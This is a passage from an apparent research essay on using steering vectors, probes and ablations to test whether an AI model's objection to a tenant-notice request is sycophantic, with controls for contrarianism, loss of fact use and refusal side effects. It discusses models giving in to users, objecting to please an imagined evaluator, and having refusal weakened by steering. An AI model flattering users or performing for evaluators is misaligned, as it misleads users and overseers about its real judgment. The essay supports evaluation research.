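A direct comparison would start with a model that often endorses claims it can identify as false and also accepts true ones. The experimenter would subtract a direction at a layer where the two kinds of agreement are represented separately, then count how often each still occurs. Neither study did this, so the evidence that sycophancy can be separated from other agreement is stronger for creating sycophancy than for removing it.

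### Sycophancy about facts and about opinions

The tenant notice is not a question of fact, so a direction computed from arithmetic might not affect it, even if that direction carries only sycophancy. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested whether directions carry over between factual and opinion conversations. In the factual conversations, the assistant corrected a false claim and the user insisted that the correction was wrong. In the opinion conversations, the assistant answered a strong opinion with a neutral position, and the user pushed back in the same words as in the factual ones. They computed a direction for giving in from each set and tested each direction on both sets.

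| | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the two directions | 0.84 | −0.11 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, factual direction (points) | 68 | 22 |
| Change in factual sycophancy, opinion direction (points) | 64 | 11 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, opinion direction (points) | 80 | 59 |
| Change in opinion sycophancy, factual direction (points) | 82 | 19 |

In Gemma, either direction works for both factual and opinion sycophancy. In Llama, the two directions are nearly perpendicular and carry over poorly from one kind of sycophancy to the other. The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Llama's factual direction was weak on both kinds, changing opinion sycophancy by 19 points and factual sycophancy by only 22. Steering Llama with the two directions separately still reduced opinion sycophancy to 7% at an acceptable quality of reply, compared with 14%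 for one combined direction.

Baez and colleagues also trained probes, with similar results, but in Gemma a classifier given only the words of the replies did almost as well. Replies that give in tend to open with phrases like "You're right to push back", so the probes may have been detecting wording. This is less of a problem for the steering results, because they measure how the direction changes new replies.

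The objection test therefore needs to measure how far a direction generalizes in each model. A user's wish to hear an objection differs more from both datasets than they differ from each other. If removing a factual sycophancy direction from Llama didn't remove its objection, the most likely explanation might be that the direction had never applied to objections.

### General doubt lowers the same score

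A direction can also lower sycophancy scores without being derived from sycophancy data. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues compared ready-made vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge with an ordinary CAA sycophancy vector, using philosophical questions where the user had stated a view. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it acts as its usual assistant.

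The table shows the change in the model's preference for the user's answer, as a difference in log-probability, and in the share of questions on which it chose that answer, in percentage points.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B, preference | Gemma 2 27B, share | Qwen 3 32B, preference | Qwen 3 32B, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAA | −0.88 | −8.9 | −1.97 | −20.9 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −9.6 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
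| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −8.7 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −9.3 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Random, average of ten | −0.15 | +3.0 | −0.76 | −1.6 |

By the first measure, the three roles achieved 68% of CAA's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. By the second, they matched CAA on Gemma but achieved only about 62% of its effect on Qwen, mainly because the Judge vector changed few answers. Some of the effect on Qwen may come from general disturbance to the model, since random vectors also lowered Qwen's preference for the user's answer, by widely varying amounts.

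The role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the CAA vector, with cosine similarities below 0.17 in absolute value. Very different directions can therefore produce similar sycophancy scores, so a lower score doesn't show what a vector represents. A Skeptic vector would pass a standard sycophancy test but still be a poor tool for the tenant notice, because a more skeptical model may find more to object to.

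A role's name also doesn't reliably predict how steering toward it affects sycophancy. Steering toward a Contrarian role reduced sycophancy on Gemma, but on Qwen, steering away from that role reduced it. Roles such as Peacekeeper and Collaborator, which one might expect to increase sycophancy, had weak and inconsistent effects.

Kelkar and colleagues checked whether the vectors made Qwen contrary about facts. They gave it eight true and eight false claims, and an AI reviewer judged whether each reply contained the correct fact. The unsteered model and the models steered with CAA, Skeptic and Judge each scored 16 out of 16. The model steered with Devil's Advocate scored 13, and the reviewer couldn't settle the other three replies. These results are reassuring only about large effects. If steering spoiled agreement with 14% of true claims, as in Buchan's experiment, we would still see no failures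 in a test of eight true claims about 30% of the time. Stating the correct fact is also an easier standard to meet than agreeing with the user, because a reply can contain the right fact and still open with "I must respectfully disagree".

### Models that avoid saying yes

A steered model can produce that mixture even for elementary arithmetic. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether sycophancy explains why groups of conversing models drift toward the same few ideas, in part by subtracting a sycophancy vector from Llama-3-8B at layer 20. At a strength of 10, this reduced the model's preference for answers that matched the user's view by 58%, and the model still wrote coherently.

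When Kong and colleagues asked the steered model whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, it began its reply with "No", then wrote that it was unable to disagree with a mathematical statement and that this one was a fact. The unsteered model agreed. Kong and colleagues call this pattern forced contrarianism, and they observed double negatives, defensive rephrasing and needless opposition. Steering had a more desirable effect in another example, where a user asked the model to support them in an argument with a friend without considering the friend's side, and the steered model declined to take sides.

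These examples are illustrative, with no count of how often the pattern occurred. It is not inevitable, since Qwen steered with CAA in the study by Kelkar and colleagues explicitly agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. But the arithmetic reply shows that a vector can change how a model opens its answer without changing what it treats as true. Buchan, who tested the same model, scored replies that began with "yes" or "no" by that word, which settled about two-thirds of all replies. Some of the lost agreement with true statements could therefore be replies that opened with "no" and then affirmed the fact. Buchan also suggests that the vector may have partly triggered refusal.

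For the tenant notice, the experimenter should score the substance of an objection separately from its tone. A steered model that writes "I can't say I'm comfortable with this" and gives no reason may only be avoiding agreement. One that writes that most tenants will not otherwise learn of their right has at least included the relevant fact. A sycophantic objection can cite the same fact, though, so including it doesn't make the objection independent.

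### Contrast sets for an objection

Pairs that contrast agreeing with disagreeing are unsuitable for testing an objection. The contrast that Vennemeyer and colleagues used is more promising but needs care to adapt. The adapted version would compare objections that only please the user with objections that the facts support. Both halves would contain an objection, so objecting would cancel out. But the resulting direction would include the difference between a harmless request and a harmful one, and removing it could erase the model's information about the tenants. Such a direction can help detect sycophantic objections, but ablating it is risky.

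The safest choice is still to vary only the manager's wish, as in the wish direction built from four messages or replies. Buchan's two-sided method suggests also having the manager make the opposite request. In the invented cases below, the manager asks the model either to leave out the tenants' right to contest the increase or to include it.

| | Manager hopes to be talked out of it | Manager wants it done |
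|---|---|---|
| Leave the right out | An objection has a good reason and is welcome | An objection has a good reason and is unwelcome |
| Include the right | An objection has no good reason but is welcome | An objection has no good reason and is unwelcome |

Subtracting the right column's average activation from the left column's gives a wish direction in which the harm to the tenants largely cancels out. If the experimenter reads activations after a reply, each cell needs both an objection and a compliant answer.

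The same four cases show what the direction does. When the experimenter shifts the signal toward "wants it done", objections in the lower left cell should decrease, because only the manager's wish supports them. Objections in the lower right cell should stay close to zero. If they increase, the vector is making the model contrary, and an objection that survives in the upper left cell is weak evidence about what caused it. The lower left cell is informative only if the model sometimes objects there before the shift. Otherwise there are no sycophantic objections to remove, which is the same floor effect that Vennemeyer and colleagues faced.

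If the direction does make the model contrary, the experimenter can try to remove the part that represents objecting in general. Let w be the wish direction, and let ô be a direction of length 1 that points from compliant replies toward objections when the manager gives no hint of a wish. The corrected direction is:

w′ = w − (ô·w)ô

Vennemeyer and colleagues made a similar correction by removing the directions for the other two behaviors before steering, and the effects remained selective. The correction could also remove part of the real signal, because a model that infers that a person wants to be stopped may already be preparing to object. So the experimenter should check that w′ still changes the model's answer to "What does this person hope to hear?"

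A Skeptic vector is a good comparison here. When scaled to have the same side effect on neutral text as the wish direction, it shows how general doubt affects objections in all four cells. If pushing the wish direction either way produces much the same pattern, that direction is probably also inducing general doubt, and the experimenter should rebuild the contrast set before testing any objection.

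## Side effects on the use of evidence and on refusal

An intervention that doesn't make a model contrary can still distort the result for the tenant notice. It may make the model less responsive to the facts in the conversation, so that an independent objection based on them disappears. It may also make the model more inclined to refuse, so that a sycophantic objection remains. These two effects can cancel out and leave the objection rate unchanged.

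### Deference to users and to other sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue that sycophancy on factual questions is mostly a flaw in a useful ability to revise answers when a conversation brings new information. Models give a user's unsupported claim more weight than it deserves. Researchers usually describe sycophancy instead as a bid for the user's approval. If the paper's account is right, an intervention against sycophancy also affects how the model uses information in general.

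One study tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) on exam questions that the models answered correctly without help. It then added a sentence supporting a wrong answer and varied only who made the claim. The models adopted the wrong answer more often when it came from the user than when it came from an unnamed friend or acquaintance, and far more often still when it came from a professor, a textbook or a group of agreeing experts. They also followed a source more often if the prompt said it had been more accurate in the past. When the user and a credible source supported different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

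Shapira and colleagues also told the models either that the user would see the answer and might respond, or that only an independent grader would see it. The user's wrong claim shifted the models' answers by about the same amount in both conditions. Separate checks showed that the models could identify who would see the answer and act on that information.

This is some evidence against approval-seeking, but it may not apply to objections. Both prompts said the score depended only on factual correctness, which may have removed any reason to please the user. The models could also answer only with a single letter, whereas a model writing to an uneasy manager can accommodate the manager in many other ways.

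The results on sources are more relevant to the tenant notice. If a model treats the manager's unease partly as evidence that something is wrong, an intervention that makes it ignore the unease may also make it ignore better evidence.

### Corrections lost along with sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues next compared how often each model adopted an answer when a user suggested it and when a credible source did. In half of the cases, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, so it looks much less sycophantic. But it also adopted the credible source's suggestion only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5.

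Opus 5 therefore seems less responsive to suggestions in general, not better at telling good ones from bad. On the log-odds scale, the gap between source and user is about 0.3 for Opus 5 and 2.6 for Sonnet 5. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference between the models may come from how firmly each held its first answer. To rule this out, they also compared each model with itself, using system prompts that warned it against agreeing too readily with the user. These prompts didn't mention other sources, but they also made the models follow credible sources less often. Across the frontier models, the drop in agreement with the user and the drop in following credible sources had a correlation of 0.87.

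To see whether the two behaviors share a mechanism, they turned to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose weights are public. Weights are the fixed numbers a model learns during training, while activations change with every prompt. For each weight w, they estimated how much setting it to zero would increase the loss ℓ on 512 sycophantic replies, where a higher loss means that the reply becomes less likely:

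predicted change in loss = −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

They protected the weights that mattered most for neutral factual answers and ordinary instructions, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-scoring of the others, out of billions of weights. None of the examples used to choose the weights contained a claim from a reliable source. The table shows results before and after this change. The shifts in the third and fourth rows are in log-odds.

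| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave in to the user on new questions (%) | 57.4 → 37.5 | 51.3 → 29.4 |
| Gave in to a user who only wanted a certain answer (%) | 57.7 → 38.7 | 73.6 → 36.0 |
| Shift toward a wrong answer after a user's claim | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Shift toward the correct answer after a reliable source's claim | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| Reading comprehension (% correct) | 85.0 → 84.4 | 82.2 → 82.6 |

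The change reduced sycophancy in both models, but it also weakened the effect of warranted corrections. In Llama, the effect of a reliable source's correct claim fell by 53%, while the effect of a user's wrong claim fell by 35%. In Qwen, these effects fell by 25% and 42%, respectively. Zeroing random weights of similar size barely changed sycophancy, so the reduction depended on which weights were zeroed.

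Shapira and colleagues then selected a second set of 1,000 weights using only claims from reliable sources. It shared 30% of its weights with the sycophancy set in Qwen and 39% in Llama. When they repeated the sycophancy selection with new examples, about 70% of the weights were the same in Qwen and 85% in Llama. A set selected for factual recall shared only about 1%. The two behaviors depend partly on the same weights, but most of the selected weights differ, so it may be possible to separate them.

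They also tried activation steering, and the result is a more direct warning for an objection test. Their vector was the average difference in activations between prompts with and without a user's wrong suggestion, measured at the prompt's last token, which makes it a type of user-opinion direction. They chose the layer and strength that best restored the correct answer on development questions. In Llama, steering reduced sycophancy on new questions only from 57.4% to 55.0%, but it lowered accuracy on open-ended trivia from 62.4% to 21.6%.

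The same vector also made Llama's moral judgments less stable. In one test, the model first judged that someone in an everyday conflict was not to blame, and the user then pressed it to change its mind. The unsteered model reversed its verdict in 33% of cases and the steered model in 66%. The damage was smaller in Qwen, where trivia accuracy fell from 39.6% to 36.2% and moral reversals rose from 54% to 62%. A model steered this way might drop its objection to the tenant notice because its moral judgment has become easier to overturn.

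### How selective an intervention can be

Other methods have a similar side effect, but not in every case. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguished two kinds of changed answer. A model may abandon a correct answer because the user objects without giving a reason, or it may correct a wrong answer after seeing a reference note that supports the right one.

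When Llama-3.1-8B was trained to hold its answers under pressure, the share of correct answers it abandoned on a fact-checking dataset fell by 32.9 percentage points, but the share of wrong answers it corrected after seeing evidence fell by 53.7 points. On questions about less well-known people and works, the same type of training reduced abandoned correct answers by 41.9 points and increased corrections by 9.6 points. An experimenter therefore has to measure the effect on corrections separately for each type of material.

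The side effects also depend on how sycophancy is removed. In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025), models fine-tuned on ordinary anti-sycophancy data accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of correct answers that users offered tentatively. When a method trained the models' reasoning instead, they accepted 64.8% to 79.6%.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the tradeoff comes from a shared mechanism, because the steering directions for the two kinds of changed answer had cosine similarities of 0.40 to 0.84. But they computed both directions by comparing conversations with and without a follow-up message, so some of the similarity may reflect only the presence of the extra message. Removing the overlap between the directions modestly increased the number of selective steering settings, from 5 to 10 out of 36.

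*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) gives another reason to distrust such similarities. Lee found a cosine similarity of 0.785 between directions for caving and for self-correction, but withdrew the result because shuffled labels gave values of 0.6 to 0.9. The same comparison would show whether the similarity between a wish direction and a direction for using evidence is higher than chance.

Lee also steered Qwen3-4B toward keeping its answers when a user asked "Are you sure?" The steered model changed its answers less often, whether they were right or wrong. The share of correct answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to 0%, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%.

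The steered Qwen3-4B had to answer immediately, however, and short replies seem to exaggerate the link between caving and self-correction. Without steering, the same model corrected 12.3% of its wrong answers when limited to 96 tokens and 43.2% when allowed 1,024. A probe trained to predict self-correction also helped predict caving when replies were short, but not when the model could finish its reasoning. Lee didn't test whether steering becomes more selective with full replies, so an objection test should allow full replies in both the main experiment and the checks.

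### When the facts come from the manager

The model's objection to the notice is based on two facts in the manager's message: the tenants have thirty days to contest the increase, and most will learn this from the notice or not at all. The manager, who is the user, also expresses unease. An intervention that makes the model give less weight to everything the user says could remove the objection even if it didn't depend on that unease. The model might still respond well to evidence from other sources, but this conversation contains none.

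Attributing the facts to another source would not fully solve the problem. Ma and colleagues found that models used the same reference note less when the user presented it as a personal belief. Qwen3-8B corrected 53.7% of its wrong answers when given the note alone, but only 40.0% when the user introduced it with "I think". A model may therefore use the facts more if the user quotes the lease or a housing office guide. But zeroing the weights also reduced the effect of reliable sources, so quoted facts could lose influence too.

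The model may still use plain facts from the user even if it responds less to corrections. The models with zeroed weights could still answer questions about a passage and learn arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt. They had mainly become less responsive to claims that contradicted their own answers. The thirty-day period probably doesn't contradict anything the model believes. The claim that most tenants won't learn of their right elsewhere might contradict a belief, if the model assumes that landlords normally send a separate leaflet. The model is therefore most likely to disregard the user's facts when they contradict a reassuring assumption about the request.

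### Steering sycophancy during a reply

Interference with refusal is harder to predict. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) studied sycophancy and refusal in three Qwen3.5 base models (2B, 9B and 35B-A3B). They first tested whether a direction could control sycophancy while a model wrote its reply, then used the same direction during training in separate experiments.

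Wang and colleagues found the direction with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each model wrote a sycophantic and an independent answer to each of 1,400 requests, and the researchers chose the feature whose activation differed most, on average, between the two answers. The requests covered bad plans, false premises and biased judgments, among other subjects. One-seventh were harmful, and for these the sycophantic answer complied and the independent answer did not, so the feature may also carry some information about refusal.

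In the 2B model, adding the direction turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic (87.7%). Subtracting it at the same strength turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent (57.4%). An AI judge labeled the answers, and repetitive or unclear ones did not count as successes. Each starting label came from a single unsteered reply, and replies were partly random, so some answers might have changed category on a second attempt without steering.

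The asymmetry is a problem for the tenant notice because the tester needs to remove sycophancy, which was the harder change. In the 2B model, more than 40% of sycophantic answers did not become independent. If a wish direction worked equally poorly, many sycophantic objections would survive only because the intervention was too weak. This experiment did not measure refusal separately.

### Refusal after training

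Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that learns less sycophancy during training also refuses more harmful requests. They trained the models on a mixture of sycophantic answers and ordinary instructions. In some runs, they added the sycophancy direction to the activations throughout training. Because this already pushed the model toward sycophantic answers, it needed to learn less of the behavior in its weights. They removed the direction before testing, so the results show the effect of the changed weights, not of steering during a reply.

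In the 35B-A3B model, the sycophancy rate after training was 33% with this method, compared with 86% after ordinary training on the same answers. Refusal of 296 plainly harmful requests rose only from 80% to 82%. In the 2B model, sycophancy fell by 43 percentage points, but refusal also fell by 7 points. Random directions sometimes increased refusal at least as much as the sycophancy direction did, so an increase in refusal does not show that an intervention worked by reducing sycophancy.

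The results differed when the user pressed the model to comply. Wang and colleagues added a short passage to each harmful request that appealed to praise, trust, dependence or disappointment and asked the model not to refuse. The table compares the original models with two versions trained on sycophantic answers, one with the added signal and one without. In all three models, the signal was stronger than in the earlier comparison.

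| Refusals (%) | Original model | Ordinary training | Training with added signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, plain request | 41.9 | 41.9 | 75.7 |
| 2B, with pressure | 65.2 | 57.4 | 75.0 |
| 9B, plain request | 87.2 | 78.4 | 76.7 |
| 9B, with pressure | 90.9 | 65.5 | 80.1 |
| 35B-A3B, plain request | 88.9 | 80.4 | 85.8 |
| 35B-A3B, with pressure | 91.9 | 64.2 | 90.5 |

Ordinary training on sycophantic answers weakened refusal under pressure in all three models, and the added signal prevented much or all of the loss. But Wang and colleagues chose these versions from many candidates and did not test random directions under pressure, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depended on the sycophancy feature. In the 2B model, the result also depended heavily on the signal's strength. Refusal of plain requests fell by 7 points at a strength of 5 but rose by 34 points at a strength of 10.

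The original models refused more often when users pressed them to comply. One likely reason is that a request not to refuse suggests that there is something to refuse. Similarly, a manager who writes "please just write it" may alert the model to a problem. If the model objects less once the signal of what the manager wants is removed, it may have been using the manager's insistence as evidence of a problem.

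### How refusal can affect the objection

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about steering during a reply. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, they found that sycophancy vectors tend to point against the direction associated with refusal. Subtracting such a vector could therefore make a model refuse more, whatever the manager wants, and the objection to the tenant notice might survive for that reason.

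A wish direction that points toward "wants to be stopped" could have the opposite problem. If it overlaps with refusal, steering toward "wants it done" could suppress refusal and remove an independent objection. No published study appears to have measured this overlap. Subtracting the known refusal direction from the vector may reduce the interference but might not eliminate it, because refusal depends on more than one direction, as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) notes.

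A model may also object to the notice but still write it, and it is unclear whether such objections depend on the same signals as refusals. The experimenter should therefore count these objections separately from refusals. If only refusals increase after the intervention, the model may have become more cautious without becoming more concerned about the tenants.

### Checking whether the model still uses the facts

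The simplest check is to use separate copies of the conversation to ask the steered model factual questions, such as how long the tenants have to contest the increase and how they will learn of their right to do so. Wrong answers would show that the intervention had damaged the model's understanding of the case. Correct answers are weaker evidence, because a model may repeat a fact without using it in its judgment. Llama, for example, kept its reading comprehension after losing much of its response to corrections.

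A better check changes the facts while keeping the manager's wish the same. In a second version of the message, every tenant has already received a separate letter explaining the right to contest, so leaving that right out of the notice does much less harm. If the model uses this fact, it should object less often to the second version, both before and after the intervention.

The invented figures below show why the experimenter needs both versions. In both possible results, the intervention lowers the original objection rate from 95% to 72%.

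| | Objections when tenants have not been told | Objections when tenants already know | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 95% | 20% | 4.3 |
| After, with the facts still in use | 72% | 3% | 4.4 |
| After, with less use of the facts | 72% | 20% | 2.3 |

In the second row, the intervention makes objections less likely in both cases, but the facts make about as much difference as before. In the third row, the facts make much less difference, so at least part of the fall in the first column comes from the model using them less. The experimenter should repeat this comparison across many requests, because random variation in a single request could easily hide a change of this size.

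### Checking corrections from a reliable source

The next check tests whether the model can still change its mind for a good reason. The manager might first say that all the tenants have received the letter, and a message from the housing office then says it was never sent. A responsive model should now object more. The experimenter should also test the reverse case, in which the manager says no letter was sent and the office then says it was. Objections should then become less common. Both cases are needed because an intervention that simply suppresses objections would also reduce them in the second case, which could be mistaken for good use of the correction.

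The test should also include the same corrections from the manager, with no supporting evidence. Removing a general sycophancy direction should ideally make the model respond less to these unsupported corrections and no differently to the housing office's. Removing a wish direction should change neither response, because neither correction reveals what the manager hopes to hear. If both responses shrink, the removed direction probably affects how the model uses information in general.

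### Checking unrelated requests and random directions

The experimenter also needs requests that have nothing to do with tenants or with users' wishes about objections. Narrowly built steering vectors can change behavior in unrelated areas, as Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) found in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. A suitable set would include:

- ordinary tasks, such as planning a meal, to which the model should not object
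- harmless requests that sound risky, to detect unnecessary refusals
- requests from an established safety test that the model should refuse, with and without pressure from the user
- general knowledge questions, to detect damage like the loss of trivia accuracy in Llama

If the model starts objecting to meal plans or refusing harmless requests, a surviving objection to the tenant notice is weak evidence of why the model objected. If it starts complying with requests it should refuse, the intervention has weakened refusal in general and may have weakened the objection too.

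The experimenter should repeat all of these checks with random directions, using an intervention of the same size. In Qwen3-8B, Lee found that random directions changed caving and self-correction together, so even a vector with no particular meaning can produce the tradeoff between resisting pressure and accepting corrections. If random directions reduce the model's use of the tenant facts as much as the wish direction does, the loss probably comes from general disturbance, and a weaker intervention may avoid it. If only the wish direction causes the loss, that direction probably carries information about the facts, and the experimenter should rebuild it from examples that separate facts from wishes more carefully.

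## What survival and collapse each show

Once a wish direction has passed these checks, the experimenter can use it on the tenant notice and measure how often the AI objects. A single objection rate is hard to interpret on its own, so the experimenter has to compare the rates for all three versions of the manager's message before and after the intervention.

### Three versions, before and after

The figures in this example are invented. The experimenter sends each version many times and counts the replies that object to leaving out the tenants' right, whether or not the model then writes the notice. The model objects in 90% of runs with the reluctant manager, 60% with the plain message and 30% with the hurried manager. The experimenter then removes the wish signal by mean ablation, which gives every message the same average wish component, and counts again. The table shows three possible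 results.

| | Reluctant | Plain | Hurried | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 90% | 60% | 30% | The wish affects the rate |
| After, all near 60% | 61% | 59% | 60% | The wish moved the rate, but an objection remains without it |
| After, all near 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% | The objection needed the signal, or the model lost the facts |
| After, unchanged | 89% | 60% | 31% | The removal failed |

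If the rates meet near 60%, the objection has survived, but not in every run. Of every 90 objections to the reluctant manager, about 60 would remain if the manager had no particular wish, and only about 30 if the manager wanted the notice done. This assumes that a wish to be stopped only ever adds objections and a wish to have the notice done only ever removes them. An independent objection has to survive the opposite wish too, so only about a third of these objections qualify. The experimenter can test this directly by swapping the hurried manager's wish component into the reluctant manager's run, which should lower the rate to about 30%.

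If the rates meet near 10%, that alone doesn't show that the objection was sycophantic. The model objected to the hurried manager in 30% of runs, even though the message strongly suggested that an objection was unwelcome, so merely neutralizing the wish shouldn't push the rate below 30%. Either the objection needed something that the direction represents in all three messages, such as an assumption that users want to hear about problems, or the intervention damaged something else, most likely the model's use of the facts. The experimenter should therefore run the version in which every tenant already knows of the right before calling the objection sycophantic.

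If nothing changes, the intervention has not removed the wish, because the wish plainly had an effect before and removing it should have ended that effect. Buchan's attempt to steer Mistral-7B was inconclusive for much the same reason.

An experimenter who tested only the reluctant manager would interpret these results backwards. An objection remains in 89% of runs after the failed removal but only 61% after a successful one, so the failed removal would look like stronger survival.

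### Why the gap between versions is the check

Before the intervention, the manager's apparent wish made a difference of 60 percentage points. Any gap that remains afterwards means the wish still affects the model's reply by some route. A probe can show only whether one classifier can still detect the wish at one place in the model.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, judged an intervention this way in résumé screening. They gave models résumés that differed only in details signaling the candidate's race or gender. Although the prompts warned against bias, interview rates differed between groups by up to 12 percentage points once the prompts also included realistic details about the employer. In four open models, Karvonen and Marks then moved each activation's component along the race and gender directions to the midpoint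 between the two groups' averages, which reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points. In settings that had shown no bias, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 points, so the models were still making much the same decisions.

Two details of that experiment are useful for the tenant notice. First, it moved the component to a midpoint, which is a form of mean ablation. Setting the component to zero is simpler, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Second, the directions came from short synthetic scenarios, yet using them still closed the gap when the only hint of race was a college affiliation. That is encouraging for cases where only a manager's tone shows what the manager wants, although the probes Holmov and colleagues trained did not transfer as well.

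Race should make no difference to a hiring decision, so Karvonen and Marks aimed to close the gap between racial groups. In an objection test, a closed gap only shows that the removal worked. The result is the level at which the objection rates meet.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, separated the two requirements. An intervention is complete if it fully changes the property it targets, and selective if it leaves other properties alone. They scored both from 0 to 1 with validation probes, trained on different data from the probes that guided the intervention, and combined the scores as a harmonic mean:

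reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

An intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.5 scores 0.64. One that does nothing is perfectly selective but scores 0 because its completeness is 0. No tested method was reliable at every layer, and replacing a property with its opposite was far more reliable than removing it. The tests covered only BERT, an early language model, and only whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, so the ranking may not hold for a modern assistant. The result is still a good reason to repeat the experiment by replacing the sycophancy or user-opinion signal with its opposite instead of removing it.

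A gap may also close only partly. If the rates after the intervention are 75%, 60% and 45%, the gap has halved in percentage points and shrunk from 3.0 to 1.3 in log-odds. The 75% still partly reflects the user's wish, so the experimenter should improve the removal before interpreting that rate.

Random variation limits how small a gap the experimenter can rule out. With 200 runs per version and rates near 60%, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two versions is about 10 points. With 1,000 runs per version, it is about 4 points. To claim that the remaining gap is under 10 points, the experimenter needs closer to 1,000 runs per version. The experimenter also needs many different scenarios to show that the result isn't peculiar to tenants.

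A closed gap can mislead in two ways. If the intervention has broken the model, all three rates may fall to zero. The model may also infer the same wish from all three messages, for example that anyone who mentions tenants' rights to an AI is testing its conscience. A direction built from the differences between messages would miss that inference because it is common to all three.

If the model objects to all three managers in at least 95% of runs, the prompts alone suggest that the manager's apparent wish has little effect. Objections of principle may often follow this pattern. The experimenter can't use such a request to test whether the removal works, because the objection rate already barely differs between managers. The removal has to be checked on other requests, where the wish does make a difference, before it is used on this one.

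### Other reasons an objection can survive

Even when the rates meet near 60%, the objection may have survived for reasons other than the model's assessment of the notice. Each explanation in the table predicts another result the experimenter can look for.

| Why the objection may have survived | What the experimenter would also see |
|---|---|
| Incomplete removal | Part of the gap between the versions remains |
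| A contrarian push | The model also objects more to harmless requests, such as including the tenants' right |
| A firm starting point | The log-odds fall as much as they do for objections that disappeared |
| A trained refusal habit | The model objects about as often when every tenant already knows of the right |
| An objection aimed at an evaluator | The model objects less when nobody seems to be assessing it |

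Incomplete removal is the first explanation to rule out, because the wish can affect the model's answer through several routes, including separate heads for vague pushback. The experimenter may also have removed the wrong kind of sycophancy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* reports no consistent evidence that deference on factual questions shares a mechanism with inflated feedback on a user's work or excessive validation of a user's views. Targeting the wrong kind could also explain why agreement on Buchan's question about zoos resisted steering.

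An objection can also return partway through a reply. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered models away from their assigned task, and some recovered while the steering was still active. These models would write something like "wait, that's not right" and go back to the subject. Llama-3.3-70B did this explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did it less often. The researchers identified 26 internal features linked to the recovery, and setting them to zero reduced the rate of repeated attempts by 25%.

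The steering in that study took a model off its task, which is a much cruder disturbance than a changed wish. But a model might similarly begin the tenant notice, break off and object. That could happen because it has inferred the manager's unease again from the message, or because writing the notice made the omission relevant again. The experimenter should record where in the reply each objection starts, and separately analyze late objections that appear only under the intervention, since they may be a reaction to the steering.

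A trained refusal habit raises a different problem because it produces objections that don't depend on the user's wish. The model might object whenever a request combines "tenants" with "leave out", without taking into account that most of the tenants have no other way to learn about their right. Only changing the facts can expose this habit, since the objection would survive removing the wish. Survival therefore shows at most that the objection doesn't depend on pleasing this user, not that the model has weighed the harm.

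The same limit applies to an objection meant for someone else. A model may object because the request looks like a safety test and its training rewarded objecting in such tests. This is very close to sycophancy, but the model is pleasing an imagined evaluator, so removing the manager's wish doesn't remove the objection. The closest study, by Shapira and colleagues, compared answers shown to the user with answers shown only to a private grader. It used exam questions, so it provides little evidence about whether models object to impress a grader.

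An experimenter could also vary who reads the assistant's reply in the tenant notice case, but the change of reader must not change the stakes. If the prompt says that a compliance officer will read the reply, the officer might catch the omission, so the model would have less reason to object. A better choice is a reader with no influence over the notice, such as someone who later rates the assistant's writing style.

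### Other reasons an objection can collapse

An objection can also collapse even if it didn't depend on the removed signals. The intervention may have made the model rely less on facts from the user. The experimenter can check this by changing those facts and seeing whether the objection rate still changes. Or the intervention may have damaged the model more generally, in which case intervening on random directions of the same size will also reduce objections, and more replies will be garbled or off topic.

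The objection may also have been weak from the start. On the plain version of the tenant notice, the AI objects in 60% of runs before the signals are removed, so a modest side effect of the removal could bring the rate below half. That would count as a collapse if survival means objecting in most runs.

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) describes a useful test, in which adding a direction should produce more of the behavior it controls and removing it should produce less. With the plain message, pushing the signal toward "wants to be stopped" should raise the objection rate toward 90%, and pushing it toward "wants it done" should lower it toward 30%. If the rate falls in both cases, the collapse is not evidence of sycophancy.

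The remaining explanation is that the objection may have depended, for a good reason, on what the user wants. This is harder to test for because nothing has gone wrong inside the model.

### When the user's wants are a good reason to object

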